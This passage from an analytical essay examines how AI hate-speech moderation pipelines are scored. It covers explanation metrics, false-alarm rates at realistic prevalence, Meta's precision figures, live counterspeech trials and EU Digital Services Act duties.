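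Not replying now scores zero on every post. If q measures how much better a reply is than no reply, a miss needs no further penalty, because the total already lacks the benefit a reply would have added.

A single value of c doesn't account for the tone of a reply. Researchers could ask people to rate the harm of each unwarranted reply, which would give better scores to systems that express doubt. But unwarranted replies have no references to reuse, so researchers would have to pay for new ratings every time they tested a system.

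### Two systems ranked six times

Suppose two systems, A and B, each process 500 harmful and 500 harmless posts. Both explain every decision and reply to every post they flag. Raters give a good explanation 1 point, a partly right one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 350 | 450 |
| Missed | 150 | 50 |
| False alarms | 10 | 50 |
| Rightly passed | 490 | 450 |
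| Right label, good explanation | 600 | 558 |
| Right label, partly right explanation | 144 | 252 |
| Right label, wrong explanation | 96 | 90 |

Suppose also that both systems' replies to caught posts average 0.70 and that c is 0.10. The unfiltered score uses a similarity measure that matches the raters' scores for correctly labelled posts but gives explanations of wrong labels an average of 0.50. The cost-weighted results are per harmful post.

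| Score | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-only (filtered) | 0.80 | 0.76 | A |
| *e-ViL* product | 0.67 | 0.68 | B |
| FEVER-style: right label and good explanation | 0.60 | 0.56 | A |
| Unfiltered, with the similarity measure | 0.75 | 0.73 | A |
| Cost-weighted, 50% of posts harmful | 0.49 | 0.62 | B |
| Cost-weighted, 1% of posts harmful | 0.29 | −0.36 | A |

A explains its correct decisions better but makes 160 errors to B's 100, so B scores slightly higher when those errors count as zero. The FEVER-style score ranks A first because it gives no credit for partly right explanations, which B often writes. The unfiltered score also ranks A first, because the similarity measure gives half credit for A's extra errors. Any measure that gives explanations of wrong labels more than 0.20 on average would rank A first.

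The cost-weighted score depends mainly on how common harmful posts are. B is better than A only if more than about 5.4% of posts are harmful. If 1% of posts are harmful, B does more harm than good.

The four counts explain these reversals better than any single score. A misses 30% of harmful posts and flags 2% of harmless ones, while both rates are 10% for B. If A's error counts were swapped, giving it 10 misses and 150 false alarms, its *e-ViL* product would stay the same as long as its explanations were equally good. But on 100,000 posts, 1% of them harmful, it would send 29,700 unwarranted replies instead of 1,980.

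*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports the two kinds of error separately because models that behave very differently can have the same overall accuracy. One of its datasets pairs each post that breaks a rule with one that doesn't. The study gives the share of violations for which a model finds the exact rule and the share of compliant posts it leaves alone. Separate rates don't require an assumption about how serious each kind of error is, but they don't produce a ranking, so readers have to decide which errors matter more.

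### Why BERTScore can overlook a wrong label

BERTScores tend to fall within a small part of the scale. Sammani and colleagues list five systems whose explanations of image questions were rated by people. The human ratings range from 63.2 to 83.2, but the BERTScores range only from 84.6 to 87.0. The system with the best human rating had a BERTScore of 86.9, while one that people rated nearly 12 points lower had 87.0. Of the ten automatic measures in *e-ViL*, BERTScore had the highest correlation with human ratings, at only 0.293.

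The band is narrow because two sentences on the same subject usually have many closely matching words, even if a single "not" reverses the verdict. Stretching the scale so that unrelated sentences score zero would make differences look larger, but it wouldn't change which explanation scores higher.

Averaging also hides wrong labels. When Kmainasi and colleagues trained their meme model in two stages instead of one, its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 79.9%, but its BERTScore rose only from 0.767 to 0.777. In the two examples from their paper discussed above, the explanation of the wrong label scored 0.24 lower than the explanation of the right one. If that difference were typical, correcting 4% of the labels would raise the average by about 0.01, which would account for the whole improvement. On this test set, that would represent 80 fewer wrong decisions, though a reader could easily dismiss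 a rise of 0.01.

A language model judge can check the verdict before it considers the wording. Mei and colleagues showed their judge each model's prediction and explanation. Across ten models and training methods, the judge's average scores ranged from 3.3 to 6.2 out of 10, while BERTScore ranged from 0.52 to 0.65 out of 1. The judge could choose to limit misses to 2 points. If a benchmark included harmless posts, the same limit could apply to false alarms. A program could enforce the limit by comparing the predicted label with the gold label, leaving the judge to assess only the reasons.

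Reports should also name the judge, because judges vary in strictness. GPT-5 gave explanations from ExPO-HM an average score of 5.0, while Gemma-3 gave the same explanations 7.0.

A benchmark needs to check that a decision is correct, as well as that the explanation states it. *HateXScore* gives an explanation up to a quarter of a point each for stating a conclusion, quoting words that influenced the model's prediction, naming a protected group, and being consistent. It compares the explanation with the model's own decision rather than the gold label, so the explanation for a false alarm can score close to 1 if it states a clear verdict, quotes influential words and names a group.

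The formulas also favour explanations that call a post harmful. An explanation of why a post is harmless can never score more than 0.75, even when it is completely right, because it loses the quarter point for consistency if it names a group and the quarter point for naming a group if it doesn't. To use this measure for a pipeline, researchers would have to compare each decision with the gold label and correct the imbalance between the two verdicts.

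### What to report

A short table can hold the main results for a pipeline. The example below, for systems A and B, assumes that if they were given the gold label, their explanations of the posts they misclassified would average 0.60 and their replies to the posts they missed would average 0.50. The intervention scores cover harmful posts only.

| What to report | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
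| Explanations: gold-conditioned score | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Explanations: correct-only score | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Explanations: pipeline score, wrong labels count as 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Interventions: gold-conditioned score | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Interventions: correct-only score | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Interventions: pipeline score, misses count as 0 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Caught / missed | 350 / 150 | 450 / 50 |
| False alarms / rightly passed | 10 / 490 | 50 / 450 |
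| Assumed prevalence | 1% | 1% |
| Unwarranted replies per 100,000 posts | 1,980 | 9,900 |
| Highest c at which replying is worthwhile | 0.25 | 0.06 |

With the last row, researchers don't have to choose a value for c. A platform that thinks an unwarranted reply does a tenth as much harm as a perfect reply does good could use A but not B. A platform with a different prevalence can recalculate the last two rows from the four counts.

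Readers can also use the counts to estimate how uncertain the results are. Ten false alarms among 500 harmless posts give a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1% to 3.6%. At 1% prevalence, A could therefore send from about 1,100 to 3,600 unwarranted replies per 100,000 posts. Narrowing that range would require a larger sample of harmless posts.

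## What a claim of deployment readiness requires

A moderation system is ready for a platform if it does more good than harm on the posts people write there. A test score is weak evidence of this, because harmful posts are much rarer on platforms than in most tests, and a reply that resembles a good reference reply may not change anyone's behaviour. Researchers have tried a few systems on live users, and in one trial about a fifth of the replies the system drafted were for tweets it had wrongly flagged.

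### Claims by researchers and by a platform

Rizwan and colleagues write that PEST "has strong potential for deployment in real-world production scenarios". They also consider its explanations and interventions suitable for real-time use because the texts have low toxicity scores on Google's Perspective API, which rates how rude or disrespectful a text is from 0 to 1. The average scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.29, and the researchers count anything up to 0.3 as non-toxic.

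Some individual texts must have scored above 0.3, because Pixtral's explanations for the misogyny collection MAMI averaged 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.21. More importantly, a toxicity score doesn't measure whether the text is correct. A polite request not to stereotype northerners would score close to zero even as a reply to the friendly bicycle post. The measure may even favour wrong explanations, because a correct explanation of an insult usually has to repeat it. "The post implies that northerners are thieves" would probably score higher than "The post reminds neighbours to lock their bikes."

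PEST's error rates are more relevant to deployment. With eight examples, GPT-4o wrongly flagged an inferred 24% of the harmless memes in the Facebook hateful memes test set (FHM) and 15% of those in MAMI. About half the memes in each set are hateful. On a platform where nearly all memes are harmless, these rates would lead to interventions for roughly one in four or one in seven people who posted a harmless meme.

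Cost is less of an obstacle. Rizwan and colleagues report that PEST with GPT-4o takes six to seven seconds and costs about $0.0041 per meme, or $4,100 per million. Tonneau and colleagues found hate speech in 0.7% of random tweets. If the same share of memes were hateful and GPT-4o caught 84% of the hateful ones, each one caught would cost about 70 cents.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes a claim about enforcing rules rather than writing replies. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement". The company says it will make the change only when the new systems have consistently outperformed the existing ones in all its tests. Meta compares the new systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This evidence is more relevant than a toxicity score because it covers whole decisions and compares them with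 what the platform would otherwise do.

The published results are hard to interpret, though. In one test, AI systems caught more than twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as people did and reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60%. The page gives no counts and doesn't define that rate. Suppose people made 900 correct removals and 100 wrong ones, and the AI system made 1,800 correct ones. If the rate is the share of harmless posts removed, a 60% reduction would cut wrong removals from 100 to 40. If it is the share of removals that are wrong, the same reduction would lower it from 10% to 4%, but wrong removals would fall only to 75.

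Meta may also have chosen its best examples. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports much smaller average gains in the company's internal tests, with 13% fewer errors and 10% more violations found. No result on Meta's page is specifically about hate speech or measures the quality of generated explanations.

### False alarms per million posts

Large platforms publish estimates of how common forbidden content is. Meta measures prevalence in views, so 0.20% means that 20 of every 10,000 views were of violating content. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21%. Meta (2022) put the prevalence of bullying and harassment, a category closer to hate speech,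 at 0.08% on Facebook.

The table shows how different false-alarm rates would affect a million posts if the classifier caught 80% of the harmful ones. It uses the 0.08% figure from Facebook and the 0.7% figure from the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues studied.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms at 0.08% prevalence | Precision | False alarms at 0.7% prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
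| 5% | 49,960 | 1% | 49,650 | 10% |
| 0.7% | 6,994 | 8% | 6,951 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 39% | 993 | 85% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 86% | 99 | 98% |

For nine in ten flags to be right at 0.08% prevalence, the classifier could make only about one mistake in every 14,000 harmless posts.

The lower prevalence is probably too pessimistic for a system that screens posts as they arrive. Meta removes much of the worst content before anyone sees it, and a post without views doesn't count towards prevalence. Harmful posts therefore probably make up a larger share of new posts than of views.

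Prevalence estimates also depend on the people who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, to changes in reviewer training and workflows. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring model overlooks the same posts as the moderating model, the estimate of what moderation missed will not include them.

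### How large the gap is with current models

PEST's results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The generator in the earlier worked example averages 0.50 on missed posts when it has the correct label. With that generator, GPT-4o's misses would produce a gap of 0.08 on FHM and 0.03 on MAMI.

The newer GPT-5.5 labelled about 97.5% of Yuan and colleagues' Chinese comments correctly. If its mistakes were spread evenly over harmful and harmless comments, the gap on harmful comments would be only about 0.01. Text is easier than memes in some respects, so the two models' results aren't directly comparable. But when a current model labels material like this, missed harmful comments are no longer the main reason a gold-conditioned score overstates performance.

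False alarms could still be a serious problem, but the benchmark score doesn't show how serious, because that depends partly on how many of a platform's harmless posts are difficult to classify. At 0.7% prevalence, GPT-5.5 would catch 6,825 of the 7,000 harmful posts in a million. If it wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless posts, as it did on the benchmark, that would add 24,825 false alarms, and precision would be 22%. But if all the benchmark's false alarms were on the 40% of harmless comments that were deliberately difficult, and only 2% of a platform's harmless posts were that difficult, there would be about 1,240 false alarms and precision would be 85%.

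The same caution applies to PEST's 24% on FHM, where some harmless memes are near copies of hateful ones. But test sets can also be easier than ordinary traffic. Kulkarni and colleagues collected tweets by topic instead of searching for slurs, then compared the vocabulary of hateful and harmless posts using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when both groups use the same words equally often. The divergence was 0.118 in their collection, against 0.319 and 0.347 in two older ones. ElSherief and colleagues' collection of indirect hate was about as hard by this measure, at 0.122. A classifier tested on posts full of slurs may therefore miss many more hateful posts on a platform than it did in testing.

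### What published precision leaves out

Meta also publishes a figure based on its actual decisions. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines enforcement precision as the percentage of removals that are correct, and puts it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Fewer than one in a hundred pieces of content were removed, and fewer than one in a thousand were removed by mistake. In the first half of 2026, Meta reported averages of around 91% and 92%.

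These rates are far better than the precision of the public hate speech detectors that Tonneau and colleagues tested, but the number of mistakes is still large. The two platforms carry hundreds of billions of pieces of content per quarter, and one mistake per thousand pieces would mean 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion.

The average also combines all kinds of removals, so a claim about hate speech would need a separate figure. If 2% of removals were for hateful conduct and half of those were wrong, overall precision would still be 91% if about 92% of the other removals were right.

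Precision can also improve because a platform removes less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* covers Meta's first report after it relaxed its rules in January 2025. Meta said its mistakes had fallen by half, but it was also removing less content, and violent content, bullying and harassment had increased on Facebook.

The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate looked for harmful content that remained on Facebook. According to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), it analysed nearly eight million comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the Center's count of targeted expressions of hate rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000. Political events may have caused some of this increase,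 and a before-and-after comparison can't show how much. But a fall in wrongful removals doesn't show how many comments like these remain.

### Systems tried on live users

Three studies tested interventions on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) tested a prompt that Twitter showed to users who were about to post an offensive reply. *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's replies to Polish tweets about Ukrainian refugees. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) compared replies written by Llama 3 with fixed messages.

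| Study | How posts were selected | Share wrongly flagged | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katsaros and colleagues | A classifier chose English replies above a threshold | 5% of 1,929 replies labelled before the trial | 6.4% fewer offensive replies per user |
| Podolak and colleagues | A keyword search, then a classifier, then human checks | 19% of 1,282 drafted replies | 23% fewer likes per view on some original tweets |
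| Bär and colleagues | A keyword search, then human checks | Not reported | Fixed warnings reduced hateful posts; AI-written replies did not |

Twitter's trial was the largest, with 219,052 users over six weeks, and the only one that ran without a person checking each case. When the prompt showed people their own replies, they sent 69% unchanged, edited 22% and deleted 9%. Prompted users sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies during the trial, compared with 6.20 for users who weren't prompted, and the total number of replies didn't change significantly.

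If 5% of the flags were wrong in the trial too, about 10,600 of the 212,848 replies flagged in the prompted group were not toxic. If the people who wrote them cancelled as often as everyone else, about 960 of these replies never appeared. That harm is modest, because the prompt was private and people could dismiss it. The same error rate would do more damage if each flag led to a public accusation.

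The trial measured less well how many offensive replies the classifier missed. Annotators labelled only replies that the classifier had flagged, so its recall is unknown. The trial also used the same classifier to count the offensive replies at the end. In 18 of a sample of 100 edited replies, users had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. Some of the 6.4% reduction may therefore come from offensive replies that the classifier no longer recognized.

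### Correct-only and pipeline scores in a live trial

The Polish trial comes closest to measuring the difference between a correct-only score and a pipeline score in real use. In an offline test, the classifier had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.64. During the trial, it flagged 3,143 of 61,507 tweets. GPT-4 drafted replies for the group due to receive them, and human reviewers checked every draft before it went out.

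Reviewers rejected 406 of the 1,282 drafts, 238 of them because the tweet wasn't hateful. Most of the other 168 were poor or off-topic, and 16 contained false or unverified statements. Reviewers accepted 876 (84%) of the 1,044 drafts for correctly flagged tweets, and 68% of all drafts. If the classifier's recall was still 64%, only about 54% of the hateful tweets would have had an acceptable draft.

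A classifier had perfect precision in the offline test, but 19% of its flags were wrong in use. Podolak and colleagues partly blame events missing from the training data, such as a dispute over Ukrainian grain imports, which produced many complaints that the classifier mistook for hate.

The size of the offline test may be another reason. If the 19% applies to all flagged tweets and recall was 64%, about 1% of the harmless tweets were wrongly flagged. The labelled dataset contained only 421 harmless tweets. At that rate, a test on a fifth of them would produce less than one false alarm on average, so a perfect result would be unsurprising. The keyword search also helped the trial's result, since by the same estimate about 6.5% of the tweets were hateful. If only 0.7% had been hateful, the same classifier's precision would be about 31%.

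The team posted 753 replies. Original tweets that gained at least ten further views received 23% fewer likes per view than similar tweets without a reply. The differences weren't significant for tweets that gained at least 100 views, or for tweets that were themselves replies. Reviewers removed false alarms from both groups, so this result describes a system with human checks. They removed tweets with unsuitable draft replies from only one group, which makes the comparison less reliable.

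### When correctly targeted replies don't help

Bär and colleagues removed the classifier's mistakes from their experiment by having people check every post, and they checked the tone of every reply. They assigned 2,664 users of X (formerly Twitter) to one of five groups. Four groups received either an appeal to empathy or a warning about consequences, written either as a fixed message or by Llama 3 in reply to the user's post. The fifth group received nothing.

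Over the next two weeks, users who got no reply posted about nine hateful posts on average, and those who got the fixed warning posted 1.03 fewer. Neither kind of AI-written reply significantly reduced hateful posts. Users who received AI-written appeals to empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete the original post than those who got no reply. The study used an automatic classifier to count the later hateful posts. It also tested many outcomes, so some of the weaker results may be due to chance.

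Gold-conditioned scores can't establish that an intervention is useful, because even a correct label and a well-written text don't guarantee it. Similarity to a reference can't show when a fixed sentence works better than a generated one, though newer models or other approaches may outperform the fixed sentence. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) makes the opposite case in its title, but persuading readers isn't the same as changing what the poster does next. It also recommends human review, audits for bias, openness about the use of AI, and ways for people to contest or opt out of automated interventions.

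### Reasons and appeals under European law

Under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting service must generally give a user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes their post or makes it less visible because the post is illegal or breaks the service's rules. The statement must describe the facts behind the decision, the law or rule involved, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. A public reply or a prompt probably falls outside this duty because it leaves the post as it was.

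The duty covers only restricted posts, so a violating post that the system misses produces no statement. The share of statements that justify a wrong decision is therefore 100% minus precision. If Meta's global precision of 91% held for its removals in the EU, about 9% of removal statements there would justify a mistake.

Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to let users complain for free, and platforms may not decide these complaints by automated means alone. People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so complaints can reveal some misses as well as false alarms.

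Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* has categories for hateful posts that users appealed and for posts that the company restored. Neither gives the error rate directly, since many people never appeal, and Meta may restore a post because circumstances changed or because it found the mistake itself.

Explanations can distort these figures by discouraging users from appealing wrongful removals. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 30 of the wrongful removals and 45 of the correct ones, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly, so the platform reverses 40% of appealed decisions. Now suppose the platform attaches more convincing explanations, and users appeal only 15 of the wrongful removals but still appeal 45 of the correct ones. The reversal rate falls to 25%, although the platform has made the same number of mistakes.

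Users whose posts are removed know what they meant, so a false explanation may persuade them less than it persuades a bystander, but it may still convince them that an appeal is hopeless. A platform could check this by randomly assigning users different explanations and having reviewers judge a sample of the removals without seeing the explanations. Good explanations should reduce appeals against correct decisions without reducing appeals against wrong ones.

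### From a component score to a running system

An offline pipeline test is the easiest way to find out whether a generator with a good score can work with a real classifier's output. The test should include harmless posts, count misses and false alarms separately, and preferably use new material. Dinkar and colleagues found that close to half of the counterspeech studies they reviewed reused an existing dataset, often a version of CONAN, which newer language models may have been trained on.

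The next step is a silent run, in which the system processes live traffic and writes its texts but doesn't publish them. People then label a random sample of the posts it flagged and another of the posts it passed. If about 90% of flags are right, labelling 1,000 of them gives the precision to within about two percentage points. Measuring misses takes far more work. At 0.08% prevalence and 80% recall, reviewers would have to read about 625,000 unflagged posts to find 100 missed ones. Even at 0.7% prevalence, they would need to read about 71,000. This may be one reason platforms publish precision more readily than recall. Reviewers can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from posts that the classifier almost flagged, as long as they correct for this in the estimate.

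A silent run also produces explanations and replies for false alarms, so people can judge, before anyone receives them, how much harm each would do. The researchers can then give the generator the corrected labels for the same posts and directly measure the difference between the two sets of outputs.

Finding out whether the interventions change behaviour requires a limited trial. The trial should assign users at random and measure the result with something other than the system's own classifier. Human reviewers can protect people from false accusations during the trial, but they should record every draft they reject, as Podolak and colleagues did. A successful trial with reviewers supports a claim only about a system that includes them. If a platform wants to remove the reviewers, it could start with private prompts, where mistakes do less harm than in public replies.

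Checks have to continue after launch because traffic and software change. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. If a platform normally makes 900 correct removals for every 100 wrong ones, doubling the wrong ones lowers precision from 90% to 82%. Checking a random sample of 500 removals from that period would almost certainly detect the drop, whereas appeals might take weeks to arrive.
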